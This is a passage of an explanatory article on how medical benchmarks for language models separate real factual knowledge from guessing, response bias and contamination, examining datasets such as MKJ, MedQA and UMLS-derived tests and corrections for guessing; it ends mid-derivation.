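# Distinguishing Factual Knowledge from Guessing in Medical Evaluations of Language Models

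## What counts as knowing a medical fact and what counts as guessing

Medical evaluations of language models measure how well programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about diseases, drugs and patients. A language model learns from large amounts of text to continue a passage, and it answers a question by continuing from it. Most evaluations report accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right. A model can get a question right because it has learned the fact, because it guessed, or because the wording gave the answer away, and accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases. The difference matters outside the test because a patient or doctor who needs the same fact will phrase the question differently and will usually offer no answer options.

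*Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Medical Knowledge Judgment dataset (MKJ), a set of true-or-false medical statements. One of them is "The multivitamin with minerals Calcium and Magnesium oral tablet contains the ingredient Lipitor". This is false, since Lipitor is a brand of atorvastatin, a prescription drug that lowers cholesterol. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, called it true. Another model could answer "false" and score the point.

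That model may know the fact, meaning that it answered from information about Lipitor learned in training. It may have guessed at random, which gives the right answer half the time on a true-or-false statement. It may have relied on a habit or a cue. The Llama 3 models that Li and colleagues tested rejected 77% of the false statements but accepted only 39% of the true ones, so they tended to answer "false", which is correct here. A model could also reject the statement because a brand name looks out of place among minerals, without knowing anything about the tablet. Or its training text may have included this exact item with its label.

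Response bias is a tendency to favor one response regardless of content. A guess is best defined broadly, as any answer that did not come from knowing the tested fact, whether it came from chance, response bias or a cue. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, is harder to classify. A medical student who learns a fact from practice questions knows it if they can still use it when the question is worded differently. By the same standard, a model that can only reproduce the test item as printed falls short of knowing the fact.

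### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. After the Lipitor statement, "False" might have a probability of 0.6 and "True" 0.4.

A setting called temperature governs the pick. If token *i* has the score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

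p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

At temperature 1, the split stays at 60 to 40. It sharpens to about 69 to 31 at temperature 0.5 and flattens to 55 to 45 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Most of the medical tests discussed here use greedy decoding because it makes results easier to repeat. It also hides how close the probabilities were, since the output is the same word whether the split is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1.

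Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a poor test of whether it knows the answer. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) gave 1,273 exam questions three times to each of 13 "decision models", which return a choice and a probability for every option instead of text. One of them, Clef Flash, chose the same option all three times on every question, including 335 questions that it got wrong each time. Another, Solar Decide, changed its answer at least once on 7.7% of the questions while its accuracy stayed between 82.3% and 82.8%, which shows that stable overall accuracy can hide changes in individual answers.

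Sampling repeatedly at a higher temperature shows how often a model chooses each option. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2024) drew 100 answers to each question at temperature 0.5 and used each option's share of the answers as the model's probability for that option. If 72 answers are C, the estimate for C is 0.72.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The written steps become part of the text from which the model predicts its final answer, so it can state one fact and build on it. Freyer and colleagues found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 answered 94.5% of exam questions correctly with reasoning switched on and 85.0% of the same questions with it off. The model's training was the same both times, so the 9.5-point gap came from better use of what it had already learned, perhaps including facts it fails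 to recall when it has to answer at once. Older models gained little from reasoning. In tests by Liévin and colleagues, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 scored 46.0% on US licensing questions when it answered directly and 46.1% on average when it first reasoned step by step.

### The exams behind the headline scores

Most claims that language models are competent in medicine rest on three public sets of questions.

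MedQA consists of questions from medical licensing exams. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected 12,723 of them in English, each with four options, and kept 1,273 for testing. In a sample of 100 US questions they examined, 98 described a patient and asked for a diagnosis, a treatment, a mechanism or something similar, while only two asked for a single piece of knowledge. By contrast, 75% of the questions from mainland China asked for a single piece of knowledge.

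*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains about 193,000 four-option questions from Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams and mock tests, averaging about 13 words each. One asks which ultrasound finding is most closely associated with aneuploidy, an abnormal number of chromosomes. Pal and colleagues stress that the questions require more than ten kinds of reasoning, while *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (Martinez, 2026) treats them as mainly testing specialised factual recall. The shortness of the questions supports Martinez's reading, though the set clearly includes both recall and reasoning questions.

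A good score on PubMedQA is mostly evidence of careful reading. To build the dataset, Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) took research papers whose titles are questions, removed the conclusion from each abstract, and asked for "yes", "no" or "maybe" based on the rest. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) therefore classes it as closed-domain, meaning that the answer has to come from the supplied text, and the other two as open-domain.

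| Dataset | Task | Score with no knowledge | Human reference score | Best score in the 2026 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Pick one of four options, usually about a patient | 25% (random choice) | 87.0% | 96.9% (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| MedMCQA | Pick one of four options, usually after a short question | 25% (random choice) | 90.0% | 83.8% (Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| PubMedQA | Judge "yes", "no" or "maybe" from an abstract | 55.2% (always "yes") | 78.0% | 81.6% (Qwen 3.7 Plus) |

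The MedQA result comes from Freyer and colleagues, who also measured 96.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 95.1% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other two come from *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), which compares fourteen models. In 2020, the best system MedQA's creators tested scored 36.7% on the US questions. Scores now have little room to rise, and Vals AI, a company that tests models, says on its *MedQA* leaderboard (2026) that it no longer runs the benchmark on new releases because performance has saturated. PubMedQA scores have barely changed since 2023, when GPT-4 scored 81.2%. MedMCQA, the set closest to plain recall, is the only one of the three on which the best models still trail the best human candidates.

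### Why a case question cannot isolate a fact

One MedQA question describes a 57-year-old man with two months of weakness in his right arm and leg. His forearm has wasted and its reflexes are weak, while his leg is stiff and his foot shows an abnormal reflex. The question asks what is most likely associated with the cause, and the correct option is a mutation in the gene SOD1. To reach this answer through medical reasoning, a model has to interpret the signs, infer amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement), and recall that SOD1 mutations cause some inherited cases. A model that misreads the signs will probably miss the question, even if it has learned the link between SOD1 and ALS. It may also answer correctly without having learned that link, by eliminating the other options.

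When a question requires both a diagnosis and a second fact, a model's total score doesn't show which step it fails. Suppose a model makes the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, recalls the second fact in 80%, and guesses at random among four options whenever either step fails. If the two steps are independent, it will score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.25, or 73%. A model that always makes the right diagnosis but recalls the second fact in only 64% of cases will also score 73% if it guesses the same way, even though the two models need quite different improvements.

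Li and colleagues used single statements for this reason. They object that most questions in existing medical benchmarks require several steps or indirect relationships, so a score mixes recall with reasoning skill. A one-hop judgment is a true-or-false verdict on a statement that links two medical concepts by one relation, such as "Mutations in SOD1 can cause ALS." Judging it requires no chain of inference, so faulty diagnostic reasoning can't explain a wrong answer.

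A true-or-false question has two possible answers instead of the exam question's four, so blind guessing succeeds half the time instead of a quarter. A single correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than it is on the exam. A model can also still infer some answers. For example, it can reject the Lipitor statement by reasoning from what Lipitor is used for, without knowing what the tablet contains.

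### A working standard

It is reasonable to say that a model knows a medical fact if it answers correctly more often than chance and its answers stay correct when the wording changes. Cues in the question or the model's response biases must not explain those answers, and its confidence must fit how often it is right. This standard covers only behaviour and leaves open whether a model believes anything.

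The score expected from guessing depends on the test. On PubMedQA, a program that always answers "yes" scores 55.2%, so a model that scored 50% would do worse than that program, even though it would beat the one in three expected from picking answers at random. The number of questions also matters. One correct true-or-false answer is very weak evidence of knowledge, but coin flips would get ten independent items all correct only once in 1,024 attempts on average. A score above chance describes the whole set of questions, so it does not identify which correct answers were lucky, and something other than knowledge may have raised it. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) reports that on questions about an invented organ, models averaged 64% and physicians 27%.

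Checking whether a model gives the same answer to several rewordings of a question rules out much of the lucky guessing, because random guesses will seldom agree across all the versions. But a model can also answer consistently without knowing the fact, either because it answers "false" to everything or because it has firmly learned something false.

Cues are the hardest of these to exclude, because testers can only control for the ones someone has thought of. An option's position can influence a model's choice. Liévin and colleagues found that InstructGPT, when answering directly, chose C and D too often and A too seldom, and the pattern was similar after they shuffled the options. Seeing the options at all has a larger effect. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and a third exam set, and mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without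 them. A large part of the usual score therefore depends on seeing the options, though not all of that drop reflects guessing. A model that has narrowed a case to two diseases has real knowledge and can use the options to choose between them, and some "which of the following" questions have several good answers when the options are removed.

The same study tested for contamination by showing models only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions. It could have done so from memory or by inference from a distinctive set of options, and a match doesn't show which. Accuracy averaged 88.4% on the questions that a model could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest, so familiarity seems to help slightly but not to explain most of the accuracy. Even on a question free of every cue, one correct answer proves little, because a model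 can guess blindly and be right.

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. Models differ a good deal in calibration. In tests by Freyer and colleagues, the decision model JEV assigned an average probability of 98.2% to its most confident answers and got 98.3% of them right, while Solar Decide assigned an average of 97.9% to its most confident answers and got 89.2% right. A model that knows nothing can still be perfectly calibrated if it tosses a coin to judge each statement true or false and always reports 50% confidence.

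### Why a wrong answer does not prove ignorance

Wrong answers need to be interpreted as carefully as right ones. A medical expert working with Liévin and colleagues read 50 chains of reasoning that InstructGPT had produced for MedQA questions, and marked where each one recalled knowledge correctly and where its knowledge was wrong or insufficient. A chain could receive both marks. Of the 34 chains that led to wrong answers, 65% contained correct recall, and 86% contained a mistake in reasoning. Of the 16 that led to right answers, a quarter showed wrong or insufficient knowledge. The study had one reader, a small sample and a model that is now old, and written reasoning may not reflect everything that produced an answer. It is still direct evidence that a model can recall medical knowledge correctly and answer wrongly, or answer correctly when its knowledge is wrong or insufficient.

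Sometimes the answer key is at fault. All twelve models in the main comparison by Nananukul and Kejriwal missed the same 107 questions out of 3,076, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer. One question asks whether the Barthel index, a scale of everyday functioning, is by itself an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The keyed answer is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed the 107 keys and judged 65 of them wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No clinician has settled those cases. Models that learned from similar text can share a mistake, so their agreement is a reason to check the key but doesn't prove it wrong.

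Other errors have nothing to do with medicine. Freyer and colleagues counted failed and cut-off responses as wrong. When they let GLM-5 retry the questions on which it had returned no valid answer, its score rose from 89.7% to 95.0%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% on MedQA in the tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, 83.8% in those by Freyer and colleagues, and 43.3% on the leaderboard of Vals AI. The three tests used different prompts, and Vals AI drew its own sample of questions. These scores span more than 46 points, which is more than the gap between the strongest and weakest models in either of the two studies.

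## How single-statement tests of medical knowledge are built

A test made of single medical statements needs many facts in the same format, and writing them by hand is slow. Researchers therefore take them from databases that store knowledge as triples. A triple has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "moexipril, may treat, hypertension" (moexipril is a blood pressure drug). Linked triples form a knowledge graph.

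The usual source of facts for these tests is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US government collection of medical vocabularies that was not designed as an answer key for exams. According to the National Library of Medicine's *UMLS® Reference Manual* (2009), it brings together terms from patient care, billing, public health statistics and research so that developers can build software that handles medical language. Li and colleagues count over 3.8 million concepts and 78 million relations in it.

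### The first tests: filling in a blank

Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?*, built a test called BioLAMA from about 49,000 triples in UMLS and two other databases. For each of 36 relations, they wrote a sentence with a gap at the end, such as "Hepatitis has symptoms such as …", and had models fill the gap. The models were small predecessors of today's chatbots, trained to restore missing words in text. The best, Bio-LM, gave a correct first answer 7.28% of the time and a correct answer among its first five 18.51% of the time.

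Even those scores overstated Bio-LM's knowledge of particular diseases. For pituicytoma, a rare tumour near the pituitary gland, the symptoms it gave included headache, pain and bone pain. For a bone tumour it again gave pain and bone pain. To measure how much the answers depended on the disease, Sung and colleagues hid the subject of each sentence, leaving only "has symptoms such as …", for example, and compared the answers with those given when the subject was included. The two sets of answers correlated at above 0.6 for every language model tested. On the UMLS relations, always giving the most common object for each relation would have scored 9.67%, while Bio-LM's first answers scored 8.25%.

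They also replaced subjects with synonyms, for example "joint inflammation" for "arthritis". The scores of BERT, a general-purpose model, changed least. BERT also depended most on the sentence template, so its answers were probably steady because the disease had little effect on them, not because its knowledge was robust.

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Rewire-then-Probe*, built a similar test, MedLAMA, with 1,000 questions for each of 19 UMLS relations. Some questions can be answered by repeating a word, as when a model completes "Magnesium Chloride may prevent …" with "Magnesium Deficiency". When they removed such questions, the share for which BERT's top ten answers included a correct one fell from 6.96% to 3.27%. For PubMedBERT, which was trained on medical articles, the share fell only from 24.3% to 21.7%. Shared words therefore accounted for about half of BERT's score but little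 of PubMedBERT's.

Gap-filling answers are also harder to score. Moexipril, for example, treats several conditions, each with several names, and a scorer has to recognise all of them. With a true-or-false statement, the model only has to say whether it is true. But the test then also needs false statements, which its builders have to create because a database of facts doesn't supply any.

### How a database entry becomes a test item

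MKJ takes its subject matter from existing medical questions. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini questions from sets such as LiveQA and ExpertQA and asked it for the three to five most relevant medical terms in each. If a question concerned Noonan syndrome, an inherited condition that affects growth, the heart and the face, GPT-4o-mini would pick out the name, and a search of UMLS would return the syndrome's relations to other terms. One triple in the paper is "Noonan Syndrome, related to genetic biomarker, SOS1 Gene".

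Li and colleagues then removed duplicates, faulty entries and triples involving several steps or several relationships, aiming to leave each item with a "single and indisputable answer." This left 5,820 triples with about 200 relations. A language model wrote a sentence template for each relation, which human experts checked. The template for this relation turns the triple into "Genetic biomarker SOS1 Gene is related to Noonan Syndrome." This is the true statement, and it is correct because mutations in SOS1 cause some cases of the syndrome.

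To make false statements, a program replaces the object with others of the same semantic type, a UMLS category of concepts such as genes or symptoms. It shuffles the available objects and draws three. For Noonan syndrome, it might draw the genes HCK, ERBB2 and TSC2, and the first false statement would read "Genetic biomarker HCK Gene is related to Noonan Syndrome." If a new combination already appears among the 5,820 triples, the program draws again. Li and colleagues report that this happened less than 1% of the time.

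The finished dataset has 3,000 statements. Three of every four are false, so a program that always answers "false" would score 75%.

### Low scores on symptoms and rare terms

Li and colleagues tested 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are for older systems. Accuracy varied widely with the semantic type of the object, from 41% for signs or symptoms, 55% for hormones and 61% for physiologic functions to 93% for clinical drugs and 95% for proteins. Accuracy was also 95% for "temporal concepts", although knowledge of time periods is barely medical.

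They argue that models fail on rare terms because training text seldom mentions them. They counted how often the terms of each type appear in PubMed, an index of the medical literature, and found that types with low accuracy tended to have low counts. Their examples of rare terms are "swallow syncope" (fainting on swallowing) and the steroid names "fluprednisolone" and "prednisolone hexanoate".

Missing knowledge can't fully explain the 41% score on symptoms, because random guessing would be expected to score 50%. Even if the models rejected every true statement about symptoms, they must also have accepted at least 45% of the false ones to score so low, although they mostly tended to answer "false" elsewhere in the test. A plausible reason is that many of the symptom statements labelled false are actually true. Fever, fatigue and nausea occur in many diseases, so a randomly chosen symptom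 will often fit. Li and colleagues don't report having clinicians check the labels, which would settle this.

The PubMed counts also don't show whether a model lacks the fact or fails to recognise the name. Prednisolone hexanoate is an obscure form of prednisolone, one of the most widely used steroid drugs, so a model could know a good deal about prednisolone and still not recognise this name. Asterixis, another of the paper's rare terms, is a flapping tremor of the hands that medical students learn as a sign of liver failure. PubMed counts measure how often authors write a word, which is a rough guide to how often the related fact appeared in a model's training data.

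The wording of the relation can cause errors too. One MKJ item reads "Gastrointestinal Tract is primary anatomic site of disease Extrahepatic Bile Duct Tubular Adenoma." The answer key marks this as true, but GPT-4o-mini answered "false". The adenoma is a benign tumour of the bile duct. Someone who assigns the bile duct to the biliary tract, as many anatomists do, could reject the statement while knowing where the tumour grows. *GraphMERT* (2025), a study of methods for extracting triples from medical text, found that a large language model misinterpreted UMLS relations and replaced them with its own looser versions. The model also systematically reversed their direction, and showing it several examples didn't reliably correct this.

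The type labels are unreliable. Li and colleagues list "The codeine hydrochloride is a contraindicated drug for the Deep Vein Thrombosis" under hormones, but codeine is an opioid painkiller and deep vein thrombosis is a blood clot. They also report 236 semantic types, while the National Library of Medicine's manual lists 133. The 55% for hormones is therefore a weak measure of what models know about them.

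The link between rarity and error is worth taking seriously, and gaps in training could reasonably explain part of it. But the evidence consists of averages for a few types, which also differ in their relations and in how often a random swap produces a true statement. A direct test would present the same fact twice, once with the common name and once with the rare one. A model that fails only on the rare name has learned the fact. The synonym test in BioLAMA came close to this design, and BERT's result there shows that the design also needs a version with the subject hidden.

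### What happens when the model is given the fact

Li and colleagues also tried retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a set of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. They present it as a remedy for poor recall, but it is just as useful as a control. If a model fails only because it lacks a fact, it should succeed when the prompt supplies that fact.

The documents searched were the 5,820 triples, each written as a short sentence. One version of the search matched words and another matched meaning. The table gives results for the word search.

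| Model | True statements accepted: alone, then with documents | False statements rejected: alone, then with documents | Overall accuracy: alone, then with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64%, 99% | 92%, 96% | 84.75%, 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16%, 66% | 86%, 99% | 68.25%, 90.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12%, 20% | 82%, 86% | 64.75%, 69.25% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50%, 96% | 58%, 14% | 56%, 34.5% |

GPT-4o accepted nearly every true statement once it had the documents, so the search must have found the right sentence in almost all cases where GPT-4o had previously failed. Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model, still rejected four out of five true statements with the same search, so missing facts can't explain all its failures. Either it could not use the retrieved sentence, or its tendency to answer "false" was too strong. Searching by meaning raised its acceptance of true statements to only 29%.

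Qwen2.5-0.5B, an even smaller model, made the opposite error. With documents, it accepted 96% of the true statements and 86% of the false ones. A sentence about the same disease may have been enough to make it answer "true". For models like these two, a low MKJ score is poor evidence of ignorance, because they would score low even if they had every fact.

GPT-4o's acceptance of true statements rose by 35 points, but this does not necessarily mean that it had lacked about a third of the facts. The documents came from the same database as the test and used similar wording, so they supplied the phrasing and the database's conventions as well as the fact. A model that had rejected the bile duct statement on anatomical grounds would accept it after reading a document that says the same thing.

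The shared source also makes the false statements easier to identify. A swapped statement counted as false if it was absent from the test's list of triples, and the documents are that list. A model can therefore score well without medical knowledge by accepting what the documents contain and rejecting the rest. The 96.5% measures how well GPT-4o agrees with the database when it can read from it. Documents from an independent textbook would be a better control, as would irrelevant documents, which would show how much the mere presence of text changes a model's answers.

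The experiment also appears to have been small. Every score for true statements is a whole percentage, and every score for false statements is a multiple of a third of a percent, as would happen with 100 true and 300 false statements. The scores without documents fit the same numbers. If the results by semantic type come from this sample too, the 28 types that the paper names would average fewer than four true facts each, so a few unusual items could change a type's score substantially.

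### False statements that are too easy or not false

Swapping in an object of the same type keeps a false statement grammatical, but the statement can still be easy to reject. Li and colleagues chose from an average of about 160 objects per type, most of them unrelated to the subject. The Lipitor statement, for example, is absurd. GPT-4o-mini still got it wrong, so such statements can reveal errors, but rejecting it correctly is almost no evidence that a model knows the tablet's ingredients. Models scored 93% in the clinical drug category, which includes this statement, and easy swaps may explain part of that score.

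True statements can also be easy to recognize when the names in them overlap. For example, one item classed as easy in MedLAMA links "Acute Myeloid Leukemia with Mutated RUNX1" to the RUNX1 gene. Both of the 2021 tests had a filter for such overlaps, but Li and colleagues describe none for MKJ.

Testers can improve the false statements by choosing objects that are closer to the truth. For Noonan syndrome, a tester could replace SOS1 with NF1, the gene whose mutations cause a related condition, neurofibromatosis type 1. A model would need more specific knowledge to reject that statement. But some people with NF1 mutations have features of both conditions, so an expert might not call the statement false. Statements made harder this way are more likely to turn out true, so somebody with medical training has to check them.

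Random swaps can also produce true statements by accident. Mutations in another gene, PTPN11, cause about half of all cases of Noonan syndrome, so drawing PTPN11 would make the statement true. The check would catch this only if that triple was among the 5,820, which make up less than 0.01% of the relations in UMLS. The reported rate of under 1% therefore measures only how often swaps matched this short list, and the share of swaps that are medically true could be much higher.

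Meng and colleagues provide some evidence of how much UMLS leaves out. They took 15 MedLAMA questions and asked a cell biologist to rate the ten best answers that PubMedBERT gave to each. UMLS listed 13 of the 150 answers as correct. The biologist accepted those 13 and 20 others. For a question about what moexipril might treat, UMLS listed hypertension but not "essential hypertension", its most common form. A program that replaced "hypertension" with "essential hypertension" would create a correct statement and label it false.

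That check covered few questions and had a single rater. PubMedBERT's best answers are also much more likely to be true than randomly drawn objects, so these numbers probably overstate the share of mislabelled statements in MKJ. Even a small share would matter, though. If 5% of the statements labelled false were really true, a doctor who judged every statement correctly would score 96.25%, slightly less than GPT-4o scored with the documents.

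Database records of drug treatments are especially prone to gaps. *Toward a comprehensive drug ontology* (Sharp, 2017) combined 12 sources of information on what drugs are for, including the "may treat" and "may prevent" relations in UMLS. The sources held 192,008 distinct pairs of a drug and a use, with "strikingly little overlap" between them. Some of the mismatch comes from differences in naming and scope, since certain sources also cover chemicals that are not medicines. Even so, if a treatment is missing from one database, that is weak evidence that it doesn't work.

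### How reliable UMLS is as an answer key

The presence of a triple in UMLS shows only that some vocabulary includes it, although Li and colleagues call UMLS a gold-standard knowledge base and describe its contents as clinically validated. When two vocabularies disagree about how concepts are related, the National Library of Medicine, which produces UMLS, keeps both versions. It also keeps relationships that "lack face validity", meaning that they look wrong on their face. Its *Fact Sheet* calls this policy "source transparency" and explains that editors may flag doubtful entries so that users can exclude them. The policy makes sense for a collection meant to preserve what each vocabulary contains.

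Audits of the underlying vocabularies have found many errors. *Taxonomy-Based Approaches to Quality Assurance of Ontologies* brings together several audits of SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for health records, and the NCI Thesaurus, a cancer vocabulary, both sources for UMLS. Between about 5% and 15% of the concepts examined had an error. Error rates were highest among concepts that few others resembled in structure. Among medical procedures in SNOMED CT, for example, 15.4% of concepts in small groups of similar structure had errors, compared with 8.8% in large groups. If that pattern extends to the triples in MKJ, the answer key may be least reliable for the unusual concepts on which models seem to do worst.

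These figures can't be applied directly to MKJ because some of the audits are two decades old, editors corrected errors they found, and an error in one part of a concept doesn't necessarily make a given triple false. But the types of error persist. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* compiled links that experts confirmed were missing or wrong in SNOMED CT, and *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* still lists incorrect and missing relationships among the problems that affect searches and decision support.

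An answer key can also mark a good answer wrong because it allows only one. In *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents*, models had to match phrases in medical records to SNOMED CT concepts. SNOMED CT lists a common stroke scale twice, as an assessment scale and as something a clinician observes. The researchers could accept only one as correct, so a model that picked the other lost the point despite being clinically right.

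*Can LLMs Support Medical Knowledge Imputation?* (2025) notes that databases can lag behind clinical knowledge and omit valid relationships. They can also preserve old advice. One of the triples that Li and colleagues used as an example when generating templates becomes "Quinine salicylate may prevent Muscle Cramp." Doctors did prescribe quinine for cramps, and it may reduce them, but US regulators have warned against this use since 2006 because of rare, serious side effects. A model that had learned the warnings might well answer "false", and the test would score that answer as a lack of knowledge.

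*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on using UMLS to check medical claims. Its program, FAITH, splits a model's answer into triples, finds each triple's concepts in UMLS, and scores the claim by how closely the relations along the shortest path between those concepts match it. Twenty clinicians in the UK rated answers to a set of 16 questions. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with their ratings, compared with 0.081 for a standard measure based on word overlap.

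FAITH was less dependable on individual claims. The clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer. Of the claims FAITH picked out, 65% were ones the clinicians had marked (its precision), and it found 59% of all the marked claims (its recall). Some mismatches came from the method, since the program can extract a claim badly and clinicians can disagree about which error is worst. Performance also fell when Zhou and colleagues deleted 20% of the database's concepts at random or added 20% false links.

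A correlation of about 0.7 makes UMLS good enough for comparing whole answers or ranking models. A test like MKJ needs UMLS to be more reliable, because it uses each triple to decide whether a single statement is true. FAITH is also more cautious about gaps. If it cannot find a concept in UMLS, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score, whereas MKJ labels a statement false if the relation is missing. *Reliable and Diverse Evaluation of LLM Medical Knowledge Mastery* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reuses MedLAMA's triples to test the effect of rewording. It also creates false statements by drawing random objects, so it too may mark some true statements as false. The simplest safeguard would be for clinicians to judge a random sample of the finished statements without seeing the answer key. Li and colleagues report expert checks of the templates but none of the statements.

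## How a score can be corrected for guessing

A program that always answered "false" would score 75% on MKJ. Li and colleagues report lower average accuracy for the Phi-3 models (70%), the Llama 3 models (68%) and the Qwen2.5 models (59%). The GPT models average 83%, only eight points more than the program.

The program scores well only because its habitual answer is correct for many of the statements in MKJ. If MKJ had three true statements for every false one, the program would score 25%. Educational testing and psychology offer several ways to correct a score for such habits, and they differ mainly in their assumptions about guessing.

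### The know-or-guess correction

The simplest method assumes that a model either knows whether a statement is true, and then answers correctly, or knows nothing about it and guesses. Let k be the share of statements it knows, and let g be the rate at which it answers "true" when it guesses. On true statements, the model is right whenever it knows the answer or guesses "true":

accuracy on true statements = k + (1 − k)g

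On false statements, a guess is right when it is "false", which happens at the rate 1 − g:

accuracy on false statements = k + (1 − k)(1 − g)

Adding the two equations removes g and leaves 1 + k on the right. Therefore

k = accuracy on true statements + accuracy on false statements − 1

The program that always answers "false" gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, as it should. Once k is known, either equation gives g. The table's three accuracy columns come from Li and colleagues, and the last two columns are new calculations from those rounded averages.

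| Models | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on true statements | Accuracy on false statements | Share known (k) | Rate of "true" when guessing (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLlama-13B | 83% | 79% | 85% | 64% | 42% |
| Meditron-7B | 82% | 74% | 84% | 58% | 38% |
| GPT (average) | 83% | 69% | 88% | 57% | 28% |
| Claude 3 (average) | 77% | 78% | 77% | 55% | 51% |
| Phi-3 (average) | 70% | 63% | 73% | 36% | 42% |
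| Ministral-8B | 71% | 48% | 79% | 27% | 29% |
| Llama 3 (average) | 68% | 39% | 77% | 16% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 (average) | 59% | 46% | 63% | 9% | 41% |

The GPT models score six points higher than the Claude 3 models in accuracy, but only two points higher after the correction for guessing. When they guessed, the Claude models answered "true" about half the time and the GPT models only 28% of the time. This raised the GPT models' accuracy because most of the test's statements were false. If the test had contained three true statements for every false one, the same answering behaviour would have put Claude 3 ahead, 78% to 74%.

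The correction can also reverse the ranking of two models. Qwen2.5-3B scored 68% overall and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 53%, but their corrected scores are 2% and 19%. The larger model accepted only 16% of the true statements, so nearly all of its apparent success came from rejecting statements.

Corrected scores are imprecise because each is calculated from two accuracies, both of which have sampling error. If each model was tested on 100 true and 300 false statements, as the rounding of the published scores suggests, the margin of error for a single model is roughly plus or minus eight to ten points. Llama-3.2-1B has a corrected score of −6%. A share can't be negative, but this score is well within the margin of error for a model with no factual knowledge. The remaining two-point difference between GPT and Claude 3 is not evidence that either family had more factual knowledge.

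Nearly all the models leaned towards "false". Li and colleagues suggest that this skepticism may come from uncertainty about medicine, and so from a lack of medical knowledge. But part of it may come from the answer format. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to judge value statements, sometimes on a continuous scale and sometimes with a plain yes or no. Every model opposed the statements more often in the yes-or-no format than its ratings implied, even though judging them required no medical knowledge.

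### Questions with more than two options

On a question with m options, a blind guess is right 1/m of the time, so a model that knows a share k of the answers has an expected accuracy of p = k + (1 − k)/m. Solving for k gives

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

The best MedMCQA score in the 2026 comparison by Nananukul and Kejriwal was 83.8% on four-option questions. By the formula, 78.4% of the answers were known and 5.4% were right by luck. GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 96.9% on MedQA becomes 95.9% after correction. Blind guessing can therefore explain very little of the strongest models' scores on these exams, since they have few questions left to guess on.

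Teachers have used this correction for a century, usually by counting the right answers and subtracting 1/(m − 1) for each wrong one. They subtract that amount because each wrong guess implies, on average, 1/(m − 1) lucky ones. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) traces the true-or-false version, right minus wrong, to 1920 and the general version to 1924. Kanzow and colleagues found 21 scoring methods, some of which earlier educators had simply made up. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) uses a variant of the correction to score AI models that read charts.

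Subtracting wrong answers from right ones would give a misleading score on MKJ. A program that always answers "false" gets 75% right and 25% wrong, so it would score 50%, as if it knew half the statements. The formula assumes that guesses succeed half the time, which holds for every guesser only when true and false statements are equally common. Researchers using a test with an uneven mix have to report accuracy on true and false statements separately, as Li and colleagues do.

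Kanzow and colleagues note that subtracting points for wrong answers does not change the ranking of students if everyone answers every question, because the corrected score then rises in step with the raw one. On MKJ, the correction does change the ranking of models, because it uses two accuracies and models differ in how strongly they are biased towards "false".

### Where the correction goes wrong

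The know-or-guess model leaves out partial knowledge. Suppose a language model knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test, and on each of the remaining questions it can rule out two wrong options and guess between the other two. It will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, on average. The formula converts that score to 60% known, so it counts the partial knowledge as full knowledge of another 20% of the answers.

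False beliefs, by contrast, make the estimate too low. The correction treats every error as an unlucky guess and assumes that a corresponding number of right answers were lucky guesses. When a model has firmly learned something false, its errors have no such lucky guesses to match them. On a true-or-false test, the formula then returns the share of statements the model knows minus the share it is firmly mistaken about, so a model that knows 60% and is firmly mistaken about 10% gets 50%. An error in the answer key has much the same effect, because a model that knows the correct answer is marked wrong.

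MKJ has another problem, which comes from its randomly swapped objects. The derivation uses the same k for true and false statements, but absurd statements like the Lipitor one are easier to judge than true ones. If the model recognises a share k₁ of the true statements and k₀ of the false ones, the formula returns a weighted average:

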